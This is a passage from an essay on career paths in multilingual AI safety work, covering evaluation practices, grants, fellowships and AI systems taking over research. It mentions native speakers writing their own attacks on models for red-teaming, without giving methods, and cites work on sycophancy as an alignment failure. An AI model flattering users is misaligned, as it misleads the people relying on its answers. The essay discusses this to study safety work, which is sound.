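Laboratories have said publicly that they need people with language skills, but they also want other skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) calls for investment in people who combine fluency in a language other than English with knowledge of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and describes native fluency as "necessary but not sufficient". A laboratory would therefore find a Hausa-speaking virologist very useful, but would need to pair a Hausa-speaking linguist with a virologist.

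The forum also wants native speakers to devise their own attacks on the models instead of translating someone else's. This takes more skill than labelling answers and could lead to general work on model security. But two things could limit the career benefits. Laboratories increasingly keep dangerous tests private, so a tester may have no paper to show the next employer. Export controls may also restrict who can handle the technical content in different countries. A Nigerian citizen in Kano could be the best person to write a Hausa test on pathogens and still be unable to see the finished version.

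Grants for outside researchers offer another way to advance. Through its *Safety Research Grants*, the AI laboratory Thinking Machines gives up to six months of access to models, and it scores proposals partly on how easily others could apply a method in different settings. This criterion would favour a method that works across ten languages over a test in one. The student in Kano could still meet it by proposing a way to tell real refusals from garbled ones, with Hausa as the hard case.

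Alignment fellowships, which pay newcomers to work with an experienced researcher for a few months, are perhaps the most direct route. One that selects for programming and model-training experience would favour the people who wrote the Hausa paper over an annotator who worked on it, even if nobody considered language. Nobody seems to have counted how many fellows began with multilingual work, or how many fellowships recruit for a language. Both would be easy to count from fellows' earlier papers and the published calls for applicants. Rejected applicants' records would be just as informative if the organisers shared them.

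It is therefore unknown whether this condition holds. The forum's call for a larger workforce is a recommendation rather than an offer of jobs, and it concerns weapons and cyberattacks more than the study of what models aim to do.

### The case against the comparison

The older niches were part of long-established professions. A Black sociologist needed a department's vote for tenure, and an Indonesia specialist needed a political science department to see the value of Indonesian. Alignment research has no single career path. Much of it takes place in companies, institutes and small non-profits, and researchers can move between them without convincing a committee from another field that their work matters.

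The methods of multilingual safety are also unusually close to those of English safety work. *MPO*, for example, measured how strongly models preferred safe answers by translating 100 items from a standard English dataset of better and worse answers to dangerous questions. Someone who has done this for Bengali can do it for English with the same code. The executives Sharon Collins interviewed could not transfer their skills so easily.

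Some questions in multilingual safety also matter to alignment research in general. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* criticises existing tests for confusing a model's bad grammar with unsafe behaviour when it writes freely in a language it handles poorly. In every language, alignment researchers need to separate what a model can't do from what it won't do, so a researcher who had solved part of that problem in Yoruba would have findings useful to people who work only in English.

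Eligibility rules are also less restrictive. Foreign students could not get Title VI language fellowships, whereas both calls involving Schmidt Sciences are open to applicants from anywhere.

### The case for the comparison

The evidence on reviewers comes from the field itself, so it doesn't depend on an analogy with sociology or Hollywood. Early multilingual safety papers often appear at the conferences that Barkhordar and colleagues studied, where reviewers already make demands of non-English research that they rarely make of English research.

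Alignment is a young field, which may also make typecasting worse. Zuckerman and colleagues expected typecasting where ability is hard to judge and credentials are weak. Biology has had time to build up doctorates, prizes and well-known laboratories that help employers judge people, but alignment has fewer such credentials. An employer with 500 applicants might reasonably remember one as "the Hausa person". That would help the applicant get a first post, just as a run of action films helped unknown actors, but it would make it harder to get other kinds of work later.

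The lack of ranks also has a disadvantage. A contractor who tests models in Kiswahili has no tenure committee to worry about, but that hardly makes up for having no prospect of a permanent job and the time to change topic that comes with one.

The closeness of methods also helps only the people who use them. In the survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues, far more people had created data than had built models. The comparison therefore mostly fits people who translate, label data or attack models on request, rather than those who train models or design experiments. The first group seems to be larger.

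### When AI systems do the research

All of these comparisons use careers from a time when people did the research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. The same month, OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, although people still set the priorities.

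These reports weaken any forecast based on older careers, including the hopeful ones. The studies of dissertations and tenure followed people over many years, in jobs that changed slowly. If AI systems soon run most experiments, neither multilingual work nor alignment will need many people who can train models, so that skill may no longer help someone move from the first field into the second. Choosing research questions would matter more, and the positions that involve choosing them were the hardest for people in the older niches to reach.

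Language skills might stay valuable for longer. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in the joint exercise, the automatic judge differed from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. But Singapore's institute chose that judge partly for its low cost, and better models have appeared since. If the newest ones can grade Telugu as well as people who speak it, the laboratories will have less reason to hire them.
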